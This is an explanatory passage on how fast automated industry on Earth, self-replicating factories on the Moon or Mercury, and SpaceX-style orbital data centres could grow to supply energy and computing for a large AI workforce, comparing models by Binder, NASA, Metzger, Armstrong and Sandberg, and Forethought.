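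In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a Samsung engineer considers the effect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that AGI would raise annual growth in capacity to make the most advanced chips from a forecast 14% to at most about 18%, even with capable robots. Capacity would then double in about four years instead of five.

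Several parts of expanding chip production are hard to speed up. Assembling a lithography machine takes four to five months, and setting it up in a chip factory takes several more. Engineers then have to work out how to make working chips in the new factory. Production involves thousands of steps, and a change at one can cause defects hundreds of steps later, so they have to process real wafers, look for defects, adjust the equipment and try again. A single run can take months. Robots would be of limited help, because advanced chip factories have already automated almost everything except maintenance and repairs.

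Binder replies that the economy in his model doesn't need many chips. Data centres make up about 0.5% of its output, and an industry with long lead times can compensate by starting more projects at once. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own construction delay, with extra time to start up chip factories, and the growth rate barely changes. In his August 2026 summary, Binder adds that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth much. That is too optimistic, since his own figures show the doubling time rising from 10.5 to 18 months.

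These replies address the cost of chips better than the time needed to expand production. An input-output table treats a lithography machine as some amount of machinery with a price. It doesn't show whether ASML's suppliers could make ten times as many within three years, whatever the price. Binder acknowledges that he hasn't studied chips in detail and that one of his broader industries could hide a bottleneck. The Samsung engineer describes their own estimate as ultimately a guess, and it covers only the next two to three years. It is also mainly about robots working in chip factories, with little about robots building more factories for ASML's suppliers.

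How much this dispute matters depends on how much computation an AI worker needs. Binder uses an estimate that a thousand trillion operations per second are enough to match a human brain, but the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If the true number is a hundred times higher, a server replaces about one worker instead of more than a hundred, and a chip shortage could hold back the whole economy. If the estimate is about right, the economy may not need many more chips in the first few years. Li and Bye estimated that chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier agents, while Binder expects tens of millions of robots in the first few years.

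### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can double every year only if it makes the right mix of goods, and today's economy is far from that mix. Machinery is about 1% of US output but would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and construction would rise from about 5% to nearly 20%. Like the made-up economy with 80 machines making steel, the US has to change its mix before it can grow as fast as possible.

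Binder models how fast industry could grow if AI could suddenly do every job. Machinery and metal production can double within months, because these industries are small now and can draw on resources from the rest of the economy. Electricity takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment. Overall production also takes several years to double. With less saving and longer construction delays, the first doubling of energy supply could take nearly seven years.

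The price of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would outbid other buyers for power, steel, machinery and construction workers. People could therefore feel the effects of interim demand before total energy use had grown much, which matters for the timing objection.

Epoch AI's study of robot production offers a check on these early years because it starts from parts and factories instead of national accounts. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Even if robot makers bought every suitable reducer in the world, they could make only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Building factories adds another six to nine months in China and typically two years or more elsewhere.

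These limits can rise. Epoch AI estimates that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million if they expand reducer production aggressively. Making ten million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, which about 40,000 workers could build.

Binder's tens of millions of robots within a few years are therefore possible, but near the optimistic end of Epoch AI's range. Unlike Binder, Epoch AI assumes that people run the factories and mostly leaves out robots that build robots, which would speed up production once there were enough of them. Humanoids also may not be the best robots for most of this work. Self-driving excavators, for example, don't need legs, so the supply of reducers for humanoid joints would not limit their production.

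Companies might also be slow to adopt robots. Binder thinks this would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, and his simple model supports this. In the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13%, about what the US now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. Investing 130 times less adds only seven years because most of the automated sector's growth soon comes from its own output.

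The model gives less reason to discount obstacles that slow every doubling, such as limits on permits or grid connections. Binder argues that such rules wouldn't last, because some other country would allow the robots and become much richer. He doesn't calculate how much a rule shared by many countries would slow growth while it lasted. Slow adoption would affect the timing gap less than it would affect the date of the explosion, because it postpones both the demand on Earth and the industry that could build for space.

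Continued doubling would also require demand for the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings. Growth beyond that would require new uses for physical goods, or countries and companies that keep building to stay ahead of each other.

### Factories designed for robots

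The calculations so far assume that robots use methods designed for people. Binder drops this assumption in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Robots need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Leaving these out is the most secure of the improvements he considers, and on its own it gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year with fast construction.

Other savings come from building equipment that doesn't last as long. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billion-fold during the life of a 30-year machine. The machine does most of its work when it is a negligible part of the economy, so a cheaper one that wears out sooner would have been better. Older methods can also make sense again. Steel mills in 1947 needed more workers but less machinery for each tonne, which is a good trade when robot labour is cheap. Binder finds that the von Neumann growth rate of the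 US economy has more than halved since then, as companies replaced workers with equipment.

Better management helps less. In US data, the most productive tenth of factories get at least 50% more output from the same inputs than the average factory, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap. This casts doubt on the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar attribute to management in their first stage, although they measure productivity differently.

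With all these changes, Binder estimates a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He gets there partly by removing all the time that companies now spend on permits and by assuming that construction takes no longer than the fastest projects on record. This is important because delays do more damage when growth is fast. In a simple economy with one industry, the growth rate g satisfies

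g = k × e^(−gL)

where k is the growth rate without delays and L is how long new equipment waits before it starts work. If k is 2 a year, the economy doubles in about four months without delays, but in more than seven if equipment waits half a year. Doubling k to 4 then raises the growth rate by only half.

### How fast energy supply could grow

Binder also considers how far better technology could shorten the doubling time, starting with energy. The *energy payback time* of a power system is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Because each new panel is built with energy from existing ones, the payback time limits growth even if nothing else does. The shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time, or about a week for this panel.

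Today's large solar plants take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, largely because manufacturers make panels to last for decades outdoors. Binder's design has to last only a year. The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over soil, with two very thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots unroll it and staple it to the ground. Batteries made mostly from iron ore store energy for the night, and aluminium cables carry the power.

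With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes about 0.9 million joules to build for each watt it delivers. A watt is one joule per second, so the system delivers as much energy as its construction used in 0.9 million seconds, or 10.4 days. If construction energy were the only limit, energy supply could double in about a week.

Building the factories also takes energy, and a larger share of it when growth is fast. One of the aluminium smelters in the design has to run for about 16 days before making its aluminium has taken as much energy as building the smelter. That would hardly matter over a long life, but in an economy that doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old, so building them takes nearly as much energy as making the aluminium they have produced so far. Including all the factories raises the shortest doubling time to 13 days, and delays in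 processing materials and building the factories raise it to 16.

Binder tries versions of the design with and without storage and long power lines. Their shortest doubling times range from about ten days to a month, even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit at each step. The design assumes decades of engineering progress. Nobody yet makes this kind of perovskite panel at scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, while the design needs it to last a year. The first doublings after full automation would have to use panels much closer to today's.

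Even if the design works, it sets an upper limit on growth for only one industry. Binder calculates that free energy would raise the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year in an economy that otherwise uses today's technology, with offices and other human-only equipment removed. That would shorten the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth, so more advanced energy technology would help only if those industries sped up too, along with robots, vehicles and chips. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about complex machinery, because its supply chains are longer and its speed limits are harder to work out from basic physics.

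## How long would self-replicating industry in space take to grow?

Industry in space would start from whatever a few rockets could carry, whereas automated industry on Earth would start from power stations, steelworks and hundreds of other industries that already supply one another. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), nothing humans have built can repair or copy itself in space without supplies from Earth.

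In 1979 a NASA working group estimated how long 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon would need to make a million tonnes of solar cells. It would take 6,000 years if the equipment made nothing but solar cells, and less than 20 if it first made more equipment like itself (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

The first equipment to land is the *seed*. It digs up local soil, extracts metal and glass, shapes them into parts and assembles the parts into more diggers, furnaces and robots. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) describes how fast such an industry can grow:

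growth rate = (share of output reinvested × output per tonne of equipment) − share that wears out

Suppose each tonne of equipment makes 1.2 tonnes of new equipment a year, three-quarters of that new equipment stays in the industry, and a tenth of all equipment wears out each year. The industry then grows at a rate of 1.2 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.8 a year and doubles in a little over ten months.

### Closure

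The formula works only if the seed can make every kind of part it needs, since extra steel can't replace a missing motor. A self-replicating system's *closure* is the share of its parts, by mass, that it can make from local material. The rest must come from Earth. Engineers sometimes call these imports "vitamin parts", because the system needs little of them but can't grow without them.

At 99% closure, one tonne in every hundred comes from Earth, so each tonne of imports supports 100 tonnes of new equipment:

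new equipment per year = imports per year / (1 − closure)

If even 1% of the industry's mass has to be imported from Earth, imports limit its growth. If rockets can land 1,000 tonnes of parts a year, the industry can add at most 100,000 tonnes a year. A 100-tonne seed that doubles annually reaches this limit after about ten years, and from then on it grows by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling. If a tenth of the equipment also wears out each year, growth stops at a million tonnes, because all the imports then go into replacements.

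Raising closure from 99% to 99.9% makes the cap ten times higher, which allows only 3.3 more doublings. Unless closure is complete, industry in space can eventually grow only as fast as its imports.

Complete closure is much harder than 90% closure, partly because some of the elements needed are rare in lunar soil. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how much soil a lunar factory would have to process for each kilogram of new equipment. For complete closure, a factory built from the 84 elements that American industry used would need 2,984 kilograms, while one designed around 18 elements would need 45. In both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms would be enough for over 90% closure, and nearly all the rest would be processed to obtain small amounts of rare elements.

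It is unclear whether the Moon has enough of every material a self-replicating industry needs. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, think it does, because ice at the lunar poles contains the hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen that the soil lacks. The design in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) needs additional material from asteroids to reach full closure.

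Similarly, when engineers add a machine to fill a gap in closure, something must make that machine's parts. Freitas and Zachary point out that the list of parts stays finite only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part. If the average is half a part, the final list is twice as long as the original.

The hardest parts to make off Earth include ball bearings, precision instruments and above all chips. Metzger and colleagues expect the equipment for making chips to be heavy, expensive to launch and a large burden on an industry that has to copy it. NASA's 1980 design allowed seven tonnes for a plant to make the electronics of that time, but today's most advanced chips are much harder to make.

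A lunar excavator can run on much simpler chips than AIs need, so an industry could reach full closure, making all its own parts, with chips decades behind Earth's. It could then make all the steel and solar panels it needed, but it would still have to import advanced chips to house a large AI population. Chips weigh little, so importing them wouldn't stop the mines and power plants from doubling, but chip production on Earth would limit the number of AIs in space.

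### NASA's lunar factory

The best-known design for a seed came from a ten-week NASA study in the summer of 1980. The study's leaders had planned to avoid full self-replication as too controversial, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted that someone look at it, and four participants formed their own team. Their chapter is in the final report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982).

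The team's seed factory weighs 100 tonnes. Robots melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for a floor, dig a ring-shaped mine around it, and feed the soil to a chemical plant. Other machines cast and cut parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the factory is about 120 metres across, uses roughly 1.7 megawatts and makes 100 tonnes of new factory a year.

Freitas and Zachary chose both the seed mass and the one-year replication time as trial values. They picked 100 tonnes because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could land, and because it lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-replicating factories and 433 tonnes for an interstellar version. They chose one year for similar reasons, then checked that it was consistent with rough estimates for each subsystem. They call the design a proof of principle.

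Freitas and Zachary calculate that after 18 years the factory could produce more than 4 billion tonnes a year, about as much as all human industry at the time, but this result also depends on how the machines cooperate. If the factory doubled once a year after the year of setting up, 17 doublings would turn 100 tonnes into only 13 million, about 300 times less. Freitas and Zachary reach the larger figure by assuming that each machine helps to build the next as soon as it is finished, which shortens the doubling time from twelve months to about eight.

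Sources also disagree about the design's closure, the share of its own components it can make. Freitas and Zachary describe a seed that can make all of them. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, puts closure at only 80%. If he is right, a factory that added 4 billion tonnes to itself in a year would need 800 million tonnes of parts from Earth.

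The team didn't prove that the factory could make all its parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the report, estimates that the seed has about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. A proof would have to list every part and show how to make the required number of each within a year. The team expected that to take tens of thousands of hours of work, so they based their argument on typical parts instead. One casting robot could make a million parts in a year if it prepared a mould every 30 seconds.

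NASA never funded the project. Shorter doubling times had already been proposed, but for less ambitious systems. The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a lunar plant that doubles six times in under two years, or about once every four months. The plant was meant to supply only 90% to 96% of a power satellite's mass, and the rest, which was harder to make, would come from Earth.

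### Starting with crude machines

Metzger and colleagues propose launching a 7.7-tonne first shipment that can't copy itself, instead of a complete factory. It includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth operate by remote control. These machines build cruder, heavier ones out of poor alloys, roughly the lunar equivalent of eighteenth-century equipment, and each later generation improves on the last.

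Earth sends the electronics at first. The third generation makes 90% of its own, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them, with chips the last to be made locally. If the model assumes that the Moon never makes chips, the mass of chips launched from Earth grows exponentially, and the launches become too expensive within a few decades.

The whole process takes about 20 years. If the machines work at half speed to leave time for repairs and experiments, 12 tonnes landed on the Moon become 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 robots. Working at full speed requires landing 41 tonnes but produces 40,000 tonnes of equipment, about 250 times as much, and as many as 100,000 robots.

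Other assumptions matter just as much:

- **Sunlight.** The full-speed case assumes power for 70% of the time, which is possible on a few peaks near the lunar poles. At 40%, typical of sites nearer the equator, the industry ends up more than ten times smaller.
- **Printing speed.** Each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour. Commercial printers of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms, and at that speed one generation could need as long as ten years to build the next. Casting parts in moulds would be faster.
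- **Robot speed.** If robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, Earth has to land 83 tonnes instead of 41, or wait another six to eight years.

Even the larger result is tiny next to industry on Earth. Metzger and colleagues expect the industry to triple every year after that, or double about every seven and a half months. Its energy use would pass that of the United States after 11 more years and reach a million times that level after another 12. This growth requires each set of machines to make two more sets every year, the fastest rate in their model, with nothing slowing them down as they spread to the asteroids.

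Metzger later called the model simplistic and said its purpose was to motivate a larger study, which nobody had funded. He allows two to four decades to reach self-sufficiency.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, consider a much larger project. They want to know whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, which would take a few hours of the Sun's entire output. To collect that much energy, they propose a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, and they take the material from Mercury. They make five assumptions:

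1. The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A third of the sunlight that reaches the collectors becomes usable power.
3. A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. Processing and waste take the rest.
4. Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors.
5. Turning the material into a working collector in the right orbit takes five years.

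Each new collector sends power back to Mercury, where it is used to lift material for more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, and that most of its mass would be removed in the last four years.

The five-year wait limits growth because energy is so plentiful. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun supplies about 3,000 watts. A tenth of that power can lift about a tonne of material a year, and half a tonne makes about 136 square metres of new collector. By this rough calculation, a collector produces the energy for its own replacement in less than three days, compared with 10.4 days for Binder's advanced solar design on Earth.

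With construction delays, the growth rate g satisfies g = k × e^(−gL), where k is the growth rate without delays and L is the construction time. If k = 136 a year and L = 5 years, g is about 1 a year, so the swarm doubles every eight to nine months even though each collector takes five years to build. At that rate, the mined mass grows about 50-fold in four years, so about 98% of the mining happens in the last four of the 31 years.

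On the same assumptions, after about eleven years the collectors would supply as much power as humanity now uses, long before the swarm was complete. The power would be near Mercury, so it would mainly serve machines and AIs there unless someone beamed it elsewhere.

The model is much better evidence about energy than about industry, because it treats mines, refineries, collector factories and electromagnetic launchers as if they required no resources to build and were always available in the right quantity. Including the factories would slow growth, as it did for Binder's solar design. Armstrong and Sandberg also begin their timeline with a working automated mine on Mercury. They assume only that humans could develop self-replicating machines and the AI to run them within the next few millennia.

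### The dispute over heat

The blogger thequantummilkman objects in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that the launch equipment would melt. Near the end of the project, the collectors would be sending a large part of the Sun's output to Mercury. If all of it turned into heat there, the planet's surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin. The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 kelvin. Keeping Mercury cool enough for machinery would add decades to millennia to the project's 31 years, depending on how hot the equipment could run.

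The objection holds for mining Mercury as Armstrong and Sandberg describe it, but builders could get around it. Armstrong and Sandberg's mass estimate corresponds to iron collectors half a millimetre thick, while they expect a real collector to be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Thinner collectors would need less material from the planet, and so less energy to lift it. Builders could also mine asteroids, which are spread out and lose heat more easily, although the whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

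Heat also matters far less for the timing gap than for a complete swarm. Mercury's surface would radiate about 4 × 10¹⁸ watts at 1,000 kelvin, so the planet could take in some 200,000 times the power humanity now uses before its surface got that hot. The dispute is about the last doublings, which would come long after space could supply as much energy as people use on Earth.

### What abundant AI labour would change

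None of these studies assumes millions of AI workers. Metzger and colleagues expected robots to learn simple tasks from experience by 2030 and to reason like humans by 2050. Until robots could work alone, a growing staff on Earth would have to steer them. AIs could do that job, as well as the design work that the 1980 team skipped. If a complete parts list takes 50,000 hours, 2,000 AI workers could finish it in about a day, although someone would still have to test the parts.

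AI labour might also shorten the time needed to build collectors, which Armstrong and Sandberg put at roughly five years. If collectors took one year to build, the same equation gives a doubling about every ten weeks, and Mercury would be dismantled in about ten years. Kurzgesagt, a science video channel, calculates that surrounding the Sun takes about 60 doublings and says this could be done in a decade if each collector took a month to build. Sixty one-month doublings would take five years, half the time Kurzgesagt allows.

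Such short times require the whole industry, not just the collectors, to double quickly. The table shows how the growth time changes with the doubling time. Its first two columns end at 4 billion tonnes of equipment. If that equipment made its own mass every year, it would produce as much each year as the world's industry did around 1980. The last column starts at a billion kilograms (a million tonnes) and ends at 10²³ kilograms, a little under a third of Mercury's mass.

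| Doubling time | 100 tonnes to 4 billion tonnes (25 doublings) | 100,000 tonnes to 4 billion tonnes (15 doublings) | A billion kg to 10²³ kg (46 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 years | 15 months | under 4 years |
| 6 months | 12.5 years | 7.5 years | 23 years |
| 1 year | 25 years | 15 years | 46 years |
| 2 years | 50 years | 30 years | 92 years |

Landing a seed of 100,000 tonnes instead of 100 saves ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. An automated economy on Earth could launch a far heavier seed than NASA could in 1980, and it could keep sending chips until space industry made its own.

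Nobody has designed a lunar factory that could double every month, with or without AI. Doubling that fast would probably take something like the very small self-copying machines in the last stage of industrial growth that Forethought describes, and nobody knows how to build those yet.

AIs also can't remove every delay by thinking faster or better. *Self-replicating systems*, a 1980 NASA memorandum by Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, set out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration. An AI population would need much less time for design and programming. But a bearing that has to survive years of lunar dust needs a long test or a very good simulation, and replacing a part that fails on Mercury may take months.

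### Whether space must be slower than Earth

The studies' doubling times look surprisingly short next to those for Earth. NASA's team assumed eight to twelve months, Metzger and colleagues assumed about seven and a half months once their industry is complete, and Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions imply eight to nine months. Binder's automated economy on Earth takes about a year to double.

Binder counts the buildings and equipment of about 400 industries, while the space studies count a few dozen kinds of machine or, in Armstrong and Sandberg's case, only energy. Anything a study leaves out makes growth look faster, so these estimates don't show that industry would grow faster in space.

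Space does have advantages. Sunlight at Mercury is nearly seven times as strong as near Earth, and collectors orbiting the Sun are never in darkness. Land is free, and mines would face no local opposition. Industry in space could reinvest almost everything it made, whereas people will want to consume some of what industry on Earth makes. The vacuum is also useful for some work, such as the NASA team's plan to make thin metal sheets by letting vapour settle on a surface, which on Earth is done in expensive vacuum chambers.

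The same vacuum makes other work harder. NASA's casting robot would need a sealed room filled with nitrogen, because the water in its plaster moulds would otherwise boil away. Factories can't use air or rivers for cooling, so they need large radiators. Night lasts about two weeks on most of the Moon, so *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes* favours nuclear reactors that run on lunar material, which adds another industry that must be copied. Few of these processes have been tested under realistic conditions. Of the systems for producing gases and liquids, NASA had developed and field-tested only basic ones for oxygen when Metzger and colleagues wrote.

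These disadvantages are greatest at the beginning, when the industry is small, relies on poor materials and has to wait for parts from Earth. In Metzger's model, second-generation machines weigh 2.5 times as much as the first generation because their alloys are weak, and the extra weight alone makes them take 2.5 times as long to build. Early doublings in space will therefore probably be slower than doublings on Earth at the same level of technology. Once an industry in space can make everything it uses, no physical law requires it to grow more slowly than one on Earth, and it has far more room to expand.

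Slow early doublings matter more for the timing gap than fast late ones. Suppose the first ten doublings take two years each and the next fifteen take six months each. A 100-tonne seed would then take 27.5 years to grow to about 3.4 billion tonnes, and for the first 20 years it would stay at or below about 100,000 tonnes.

### Timetables with explicit assumptions about AI

These estimates are rough partly because hardly anyone has worked on the question. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but not about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Whether that is plausible depends on how difficult those technologies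 are to build as well as on the number of AIs.

The essay recommends defining a technology precisely, stating how many AIs there are and what they can do, and then estimating how long they would take. The only public example it cites is Binder's work on solar power on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg analyzed the engineering but made no specific assumptions about how many AIs would do the work or how fast.

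Epoch AI argues that a lower bound on what superintelligent AIs could do is useful even if nobody can predict what they would do. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build something in a few years, smarter ones could too. Epoch AI also cites past successes, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's calculation in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. It acknowledges that it picked examples that worked. Tsiolkovsky's case is also better evidence that such calculations can show what is possible than that they can show how soon it will happen, which is what matters for the timing gap.

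Work published since July 2026 has added little to the timetable. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, from October, describes a credible project for the next few decades: basic integration of robots, 3D printing and quality checks to make a limited range of products. An industry that runs unattended would also have to renew its own precision equipment, among other things. SpaceX has made lunar industry part of its business plans. Kovac, in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, reported in August that Musk had presented the idea to investors. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*, reported in November that SpaceX would compete for NASA's $10 billion in contracts for a Moon base. A satellite factory could ease demand on Earth, but its output would keep doubling only if it also made more factories.

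Forecasters have been sceptical about the fastest timetables. *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. By late 2025, 46 users had answered it, and their combined forecast put the probability at 0.3%. That is a small group, and a Dyson swarm is a much harder target than the timing objection requires. Even a swarm that captured a billionth of the Sun's output would supply about 385,000 TW, nearly 20,000 times what humanity uses now.

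## Could computers launched from Earth bring relief sooner?

Space could supply computing long before anyone builds a factory there, because rockets can carry up finished computers. An *orbital data centre* is a satellite, or a group of them, that runs AI chips on solar power. Factories on Earth make every part, so it needs neither a seed nor closure. But it can't multiply on its own, so each extra gigawatt in orbit requires more manufacturing and more launches.

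### Plans in late 2026

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites, to let it operate up to a million orbital data centres. In June it presented its first satellite design, AI1, which is 20 metres tall and 70 metres across, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026) puts its computing power at 150 kilowatts. Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, gives an average of about 120 kilowatts, roughly what one rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws.

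A million of these satellites would supply 120 gigawatts (GW). If each Claude Fable 5 agent uses 500 to 1,000 watts, that could run 120 to 240 million agents. Li and Bye's figure for chips made through 2027 is 30 to 170 million. The constellation would be a large addition by today's standards but not an overwhelming one. Chips made in the 2030s should run more agents per watt.

The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX must have the first satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all of them by 2040. SpaceX hopes to move much faster and plans its first launches for 2027. But if AI's power use starts at 30 GW and doubles every year, it will pass 120 GW in 2028, twelve years before the final deadline. Meanwhile, SpaceX is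 building data centres on the ground, and Griessel reports that it wants 5 to 10 GW of them by 2027. Matching even 5 GW in orbit would take about 42,000 AI1 satellites.

Other projects are much smaller. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026) describes several. Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would fly the company's own AI chips on satellites about a kilometre apart, close enough for lasers to link them at speeds nearer to those of optical fibre. The startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia chip in 2025 and hopes to assemble large stations from 40-megawatt modules. By May 2026 a Chinese project had 12 satellites in orbit and had run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them.

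### Why orbit could be cheaper

A solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. The orbit follows the line between day and night, so the panel is almost always in sunlight. Forethought assumes 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre for 95% of the time. On the ground, full sunlight is about 1,000 watts per square metre, and a panel in a sunny place averages about 30% of its rated output. The ratio is (0.95 × 1,361) / (0.3 × 1,000), or about 4.3.

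The panel also has to get to orbit. Forethought estimates that an array that supplies one kilowatt continuously costs $1,198 to make and weighs 17.56 kilograms, if it is built like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites:

cost of one kilowatt in orbit = $1,198 + 17.56 × launch cost per kilogram

On the ground, solar panels with batteries and a backup gas turbine cost $5,590 for the same kilowatt. The kilowatt in orbit would match that price if launch cost about $250 per kilogram. At roughly $1,500 per kilogram, the launch cost when Forethought wrote, it costs more than $27,000.

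Cooling is a smaller problem than it sounds. A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate it as infrared light. The power radiated by each square metre of surface is

P = εσT⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant and ε is how well the surface emits, about 0.92 for a suitable white paint. At 20°C, a flat panel radiates about 770 watts per square metre from its two faces combined. Forethought subtracts 137 watts that the panel absorbs from the Sun and Earth, which leaves 633.

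That is slightly too favourable, because paint that emits infrared well also absorbs infrared from Earth well. Correcting for this, and counting the heat that reaches both faces, leaves about 520 watts in a low orbit. The radiators would have to be about a fifth larger, which would add only about 1% to the cost of the data centre. Their weight is a bigger uncertainty. Forethought assumes radiators that shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, while those on the International Space Station shed about 13, and nobody has flown radiators that light at the necessary scale.

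Broken chips are harder to deal with, because no technician can replace them. Forethought assumes that 9% fail each year, based on Meta's experience with a cluster of 16,384 chips on the ground. After five years, 62% of the chips (0.91⁵) would still work. An operator on the ground would also have to buy replacements, but could install them in the same building. In orbit, a dead chip's share of the panels, radiators and launch cost is also lost, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the computers. Nobody knows the true failure rate in orbit. Radiation may not raise it much, since Google's chips survived about 20 times the dose expected over five years.

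The table gives Forethought's estimates of the cost of building 1 GW of computing and running it for five years. The computers themselves cost $25.6 billion in every case.

| | Total cost | Everything except the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, own solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, own solar and batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
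| Orbit, $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Computing in orbit becomes competitive when launch costs about $100 per kilogram, but at that price it is only 5% cheaper than the best option on the ground. Even at $50 per kilogram it saves only 18%, because most of the money goes on computers, which cost the same anywhere.

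Critics think Forethought is too generous to satellites, and a small error could erase a 5% advantage. A satellite needs thrusters, laser links and steering as well as panels and radiators, and these may cost more than Forethought assumes. It also has to come down after about five years even if its chips are still useful, while an operator on the ground can keep old chips running or replace them early. If these extra costs came to $2 billion per gigawatt, launch prices would have to fall by about $40 per kilogram to offset them, which would delay orbital data centres but not rule them out.

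Today's links between satellites are also far too slow for training a large model, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Running a trained model is easier because each satellite can handle separate requests. A growing AI population needs this kind of computing most, so the slow links matter less for it than for an AI company choosing where to train its next model.

### Starship's costs and record

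All the cheaper cases depend on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which has a booster that starts the climb and an upper stage that continues to orbit. Forethought assumes that the two stages together cost $90 million to build, or $9 million per flight if both fly ten times. Adding $5 million per flight for operations and dividing by a payload of 150 tonnes gives a launch cost of $93 per kilogram. The cost is about $228 per kilogram if SpaceX reuses only the booster, and about $51 if both stages fly 25 times.

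These are SpaceX's own costs. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only company with a cheap heavy rocket for several years, so it could charge competitors far more than this.

Starship flew four times in 2026 up to mid-November. The first flight was on 22 May (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX pushes next Starship launch back to Sept. 28*), and the second was in July. The other two were the most important for orbital data centres. On 28 September, Starship reached orbit for the first time and released 26 Starlink satellites (Xinhua, 2026, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*). The next flight left on 13 November and released 26 more. After about 22 and a half hours, mechanical arms on the launch tower caught the returning ship for the first time.

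SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages on that flight, but the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX said low fuel cut short the engine burn meant to bring it back, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026).

The catch removes one doubt in Forethought's study, which predates any ship's return to the tower, but it doesn't establish that a ship can fly ten times with little repair. The ship's underside reaches more than 1,400°C on the way down, and Musk has called a reusable heat shield the biggest remaining problem.

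### A slow and a fast timetable

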